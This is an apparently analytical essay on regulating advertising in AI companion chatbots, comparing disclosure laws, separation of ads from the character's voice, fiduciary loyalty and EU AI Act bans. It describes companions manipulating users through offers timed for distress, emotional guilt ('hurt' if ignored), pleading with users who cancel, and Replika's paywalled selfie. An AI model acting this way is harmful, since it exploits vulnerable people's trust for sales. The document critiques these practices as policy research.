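Mara can't check most of the conditions for valid consent herself. She doesn't see the company's contracts with advertisers, and she can't tell whether it made her an offer because she was upset. Legislators, scholars and a few companies have therefore proposed rules that put more of the burden on the company. These rules would require it to disclose its interests, refrain from selling during intimate conversations, act loyally towards its users, or give up certain practices altogether.

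### Disclosure

The moral case for disclosure is that people can't weigh a fee they don't know about. A disclosure rule also leaves adults free to choose, so Rosa, the pensioner who would rather see ads than pay for a subscription, could carry on as before. The company behind a companion would have to mark each paid recommendation before the user acts on it, preferably in its own name and not in the character's voice.

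The American laws on companions require a different kind of disclosure. New York's law requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice when an interaction begins, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both laws require companies to prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts.

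These notices do little about selling. Mara already knows her companion is software. In version 3 of the boots example, she is mistaken about who pays for its advice. Figueroa (2026) notes in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that neither state's law deals with advertising inside the conversation. An early version of SB 243 came closer to regulating sales tactics. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

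General consumer law does more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and under its guidance, endorsers should disclose payments that their audience wouldn't expect. In the European Union, Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers companies that hide the commercial purpose of a message. Figueroa explains that hiding this purpose is misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The company therefore couldn't defend version 3 just by showing that Mara herself would have bought the boots anyway.

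Someone still has to enforce these laws. In January, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of advertising in chatbots (Markey, 2026). He repeated an FTC warning that companies could make a promotion look like a friend's personal recommendation. The FTC has since deleted the blog post and staff paper he cites.

Even a well-enforced label has a limited effect, since "Sponsored" labels did little to change what people chose in the book experiments. And a company could label every paid offer and still send Mara the messages in versions 4 and 5.

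### Separation

Figueroa wants to take advertisements out of the character's voice, which labeling them does not do. He argues that people talk to companions for reassurance or closeness and reasonably expect the replies to serve that purpose. In one of his examples, a user describes her low self-esteem, and the companion responds with sympathy, then recommends a beauty product in the same tone. Everything it says about the product may be accurate, but the company has turned a conversation about her feelings into a sales pitch. This argument applies contextual integrity to the whole conversation as well as to the information in it.

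He proposes a ban on undisclosed promotion in such conversations, which by itself would add little to a well-enforced labelling rule. The amendment he suggests to the state laws would go further by keeping advertising out of the dialogue and out of anything attributed to the character, apparently even if the company labelled it. That would address the weakness of labels, because Mara would never have to work out which of her companion's sentences were paid for.

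Figueroa finds a precedent in the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, an American law of 2010. A customer who has just paid for a flight might click on what looks like another page of the airline's checkout without realising that she is dealing with a different company. The law allows such sales if the second company makes clear that it is separate from the airline and gets her express consent. It also forbids the airline to pass on her card details. The precedent therefore supports a visible break between settings more than it supports a ban.

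His other American example is the FTC's 1997 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, whose cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, made cigarette advertising look like children's entertainment. The case illustrates the idea well but is a weak precedent, because the FTC dropped it two years later without a ruling. A ban on truthful, labelled ads would probably also face a First Amendment challenge.

Such a ban would stop version 2, in which Mara asks about boots and gets a paid but clearly labelled answer. Users like Rosa, who are happy with the arrangement, would lose very little, because the company could still show the same boots beside the chat, under its own name.

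Payments can also influence what a companion says without producing anything that looks like an ad. In one example Markey describes, an advertiser pays a developer to train a model more heavily on certain commercial content, so that its answers lean towards some products. A separation rule would have to cover any payment that affects the companion's answers, and investigators would need to test those answers as well as check the screen for ads.

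Comfort and selling are harder still to separate when the company sells the relationship itself. Figueroa describes a test by the researcher Claire Boine, who set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the character said it missed her and offered a selfie, which the app blurred until she paid for a subscription. No outside advertiser was involved, so a rule about advertising might not apply. A stricter rule could confine upgrade offers to a payment page and bar the character from mentioning or leading up to them.

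### How OpenAI's rules changed during 2026

OpenAI has the most detailed separation policy, although ChatGPT wasn't built as a companion. When it began testing ads in February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would be labeled, would appear apart from answers and wouldn't influence them. Advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Under its *Ad policies* (2026), OpenAI can also remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's voice closely enough to pass for part of the product.

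OpenAI has kept the ads outside the answers but has changed which conversations and advertisers it accepts.

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| February | The American test begins, with no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" and none for users thought to be under 18 |
| March | OpenAI publishes its first full ad policies |
| April | It stops blocking ads by default where users seek medical, legal or financial advice |
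| July | It clarifies which health and finance products approved advertisers may promote, and where |
| August | It permits ads for legal services in the United States |
| September | It reserves the right to refuse ads that conflict with its own business interests |
| November | It describes in more detail the conversations in which it won't place ads |

OpenAI now lets approved American advertisers promote health insurance, dietary supplements, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, credit cards and personal loans, among other things. It still refuses ads for debt settlement, gambling, alcohol and dating apps.

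The February announcement partly prepared users for this. It said that OpenAI would expand as its safeguards matured, and it listed independent answers, private conversations and user control among the things that would "always remain true", but not the excluded topics. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the announcement still contained the original promise about health in August, months after the rule had changed, which would have misled users who relied on it. An OpenAI help page is more carefully worded and rules out ads near "personal health" conversations.

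Under OpenAI's rules, someone comparing dentists may see an ad, but someone frightened by a diagnosis shouldn't. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking, a firm that sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.7 percent of those it classed as healthcare. These prompts were shopping questions, not personal confidences, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

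OpenAI's November policy would be strict if a companion app adopted it. It excludes from advertising conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment, and those that reveal a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. Character.AI could hardly run its current advertising business under such a rule, since many people use companions to talk about these things.

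Much depends on how well the software recognises vulnerability. OpenAI says a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out ads, so a single remark from Mara that she can't face the next day might not stop them. In *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, Constantin (2026) reports that the guardrails that judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable also decide where the new visual ads can appear. These guardrails are useful, but a less scrupulous company could use the same technology to find the evenings when Mara is most likely to buy.

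### Keeping confidences out of later ads

A company that keeps ads out of a distressing conversation can still use what it learned there to target ads the following week. Markey asked OpenAI whether someone who had talked to ChatGPT during a crisis might later get ads based on that exchange. OpenAI's placement rules don't settle this, because they cover only the conversation in which an ad appears.

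In February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads she had interacted with, and that she could switch personalisation off. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had described a more protective arrangement. Until a user agrees to personalised ads, OpenAI chooses ads based on the current topic and a few details such as her rough location and device type. This may not apply in every country, but it is close to what the argument about confidences requires. Mara would see ads for boots while planning a walk, and nothing she had said on a bad evening would affect which ads she saw.

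OpenAI and its advertisers still exchange other data. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) describes a US policy dated 30 April, under which OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners. This doesn't contradict the promise to keep chats from advertisers, since the shared information needn't include chats. But purchase data can help a company learn which conversations lead to sales, and a system that learns this could become version 6.

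Meta keeps ads separate from its AI chats but uses the chats to choose which ads people see on its social media platforms, except in Britain, the EU and South Korea (*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, 2026). Meta says it leaves out conversations on sensitive topics such as health, sexual orientation and political views. If Mara's remark about work doesn't count as sensitive, it could influence the ads she sees on Instagram the next morning.

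### Who sees the ads

OpenAI's rules cover which conversations can carry ads, but not how ads are distributed among users. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who gets ads on the free and cheap plans. In their study with a fourth colleague, accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see ads.

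Communicate reports that researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 simulated conversations. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of median household income that an account represented. If that rate held, a $50,000 difference would cut the odds by roughly 64 percent. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

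The study can't explain the pattern and doesn't show that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people. The simulated accounts may have held different kinds of conversations, or advertisers may have wanted different audiences. Still, the pattern weakens the idea that ads are just what everyone on a free plan accepts in exchange for access. People who can afford a more expensive plan already avoid ads, and among the rest, those with less money may see more of them.

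The researchers also found that ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's claim about layout. To check whether advertisers influence the answers, someone would have to ask the same questions with different advertisers present and compare the replies.

### Companies that rule ads out

Anthropic has promised not to put ads in its assistant, Claude. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the company says that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and that Claude won't include third-party product placements users didn't ask for.

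Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (2026) uses the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can explore the possible causes, while one with advertisers also has a reason to look for something to sell. The company therefore removes the conflict of interest with outside advertisers instead of managing it.

This is the simplest way to prevent versions 2 to 5, at least for other companies' products. But a company can withdraw its promise, and Anthropic has said only that it would be open about its reasons if it reconsidered. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost Character.AI, because Anthropic earns its money from business customers and subscriptions. Subscriptions still give a company a reason to keep people using the product, so Mara would need other protection against an assistant that made her feel guilty for leaving.

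Weaker statements protect users even less. Fortune reports that two days before OpenAI announced its ads in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. That statement leaves Google free to add them later. Markey notes that OpenAI denied testing ads only weeks before announcing them.

### Loyalty

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argues that some companies holding personal data should owe their users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Users depend on these companies and can't see what they do with the data, and the companies encourage users to trust them. Balkin would require them to handle data carefully, keep it confidential and not use it against the people who provided it.

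His proposal was about online services in general, but it suits companions particularly well. A companion company invites confidences more openly than a search engine does, and it knows much more about its users than they know about it. A duty of loyalty would let the company charge for its service, as lawyers do. But the company couldn't use Mara's account of a bad week to decide when to sell her something, or tell her that her companion would be hurt if she didn't buy.

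Such a duty would also help if the company changed owners. Balkin argues that fiduciary obligations should pass to the buyer along with the data. Character.AI's users would then have more than a privacy policy to protect them if a new owner took over their chats.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe a duty to their shareholders, and a company that lives on advertising serves them by collecting data and holding people's attention. A duty to users would often conflict with this one. Khan and Pozen ask readers to imagine a doctor whose main income comes from helping other businesses sell things to his patients. Few people would trust him just because he had a duty of loyalty, and most would want him to earn his living differently.

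*Advertising Will Change AI*, by dfewer on the website of the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, similarly argues that advertisers become a chatbot developer's second customer, with more money than the first, and that the developer starts shaping its user base to suit them.

Balkin replies that a duty to shareholders never permits directors to break the law. A food company can't sell contaminated meat even if its shareholders would profit, and a companion company couldn't betray its users once the law forbade it. This answers the legal objection, but the company's managers would still gain from reading the duty to users as narrowly as they could, and users would rarely find out. That duty would work best for a company funded by subscriptions, where loyalty and income conflict less often. For one funded by targeted ads, the doctor example suggests that the law should deal with the business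 model first.

A duty of loyalty is also vague, and none protects Mara yet. A court could easily find it disloyal to time an offer for her distress, but it would have more trouble judging a companion that was simply very pleasant to talk to at midnight.

### Prohibition

Some practices are bad enough that lawmakers may not want to leave them to labels, company policy or a judge's idea of loyalty. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the main ban, in Article 5, to apply:

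- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

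Figueroa criticises Article 5 for relying on bad intentions and a fixed idea of who is vulnerable, when companions make people vulnerable through their design. The criticism about intent is only partly right, because an effect on behaviour can be enough for the ban to apply, even if the company didn't intend to distort anyone's decisions. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" does suggest some purpose, but the ban also covers deceptive techniques.

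The requirement of significant harm excludes far more. Mara bought a good pair of boots, and no regulator would call that significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law aren't manipulative in themselves. The preamble also recognises that harm can accumulate over time. This matters more for companions because, as Figueroa observes, they tend to take money through many small prompts and purchases. A user who spent her savings on upgrades over two years would have a better case than Mara if she could show that the techniques had caused the spending.

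In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that turning it into a general legal right would be difficult. Manipulation has no agreed definition, so the law might be too vague to follow and might cover a great deal of ordinary behaviour. Lying isn't illegal in general either. He would start by banning particular practices, because some manipulators take people's money without their real agreement, much as thieves do.

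A list of banned practices for companions could include offers timed for moments of distress, characters that plead with users who are cancelling, and intimate exchanges that stop at a payment screen. Companies would know what to avoid, and enforcing the list wouldn't require a theory of manipulation. But a list goes out of date. If the law banned pleading, a system trained to increase sales could learn to sulk instead, with almost the same effect.

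Lawmakers can draw a clearer line by age. Two bills in the US Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, would bar chatbot advertising to minors. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their supporters would have to reintroduce them. The moral case for a ban is fairly simple. Neither a minor nor a parent can validly consent to a companion's sales pitch, so a ban wouldn't override a choice that anyone was entitled to make.

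OpenAI already withholds ads from users who say they are under 18 and from those its software predicts are minors. The software will miss some teenagers and misclassify some adults, but an adult who wrongly gets no ads is harmed little. A ban limited to advertising might still let companies sell a fifteen-year-old a closer relationship with an AI companion, so lawmakers would need to cover upgrades and paid extras too.

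### Which versions of the boots example each rule catches

"Yes" in the table means a company following the rule couldn't do what it does in that version. The entries for version 6 assume the trained system makes the same paid and labelled offers as in versions 4 and 5.

| Rule | 1. Unpaid advice | 2. Paid and labelled | 3. Paid and undisclosed | 4. Timed for distress | 5. "Hurt" if ignored | 6. Learned in training |
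|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is an AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Label on paid recommendations | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No paid promotion in the character's voice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No ads in distressed conversations | No | No | No | Yes | No | Only offers made during distress |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Only if the fee decides which boots it names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
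| EU ban on manipulative AI | No | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The notices that the two state laws require make no difference in any version, because Mara always knows she is talking to an AI. The EU's ban probably doesn't cover any version while the product is a pair of good boots. If the companion had sold her a ruinous loan in the same way, the ban could cover versions 4 to 6. A ban on ads to minors doesn't help Mara, who is an adult, but it would stop every paid version if she were fifteen.

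A ban on paid promotion in the character's voice covers the most cases and is fairly easy to enforce, since investigators can look for a payment without judging anyone's motives. It is also the only rule that always stops version 2. Its breadth seems acceptable as long as the company can show labelled ads elsewhere on the screen. Those ads would still need a rule against using what Mara confided, because otherwise the company could move the offer in version 4 to a banner and show it at the same hour.

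But the rule depends on payment, so it wouldn't apply to version 5 if the boot maker paid nothing. A duty of loyalty would apply, and it would also cover a companion that begged her not to cancel. A list of banned practices could cover the begging sooner, since legislators could write it without first deciding everything that loyalty requires.
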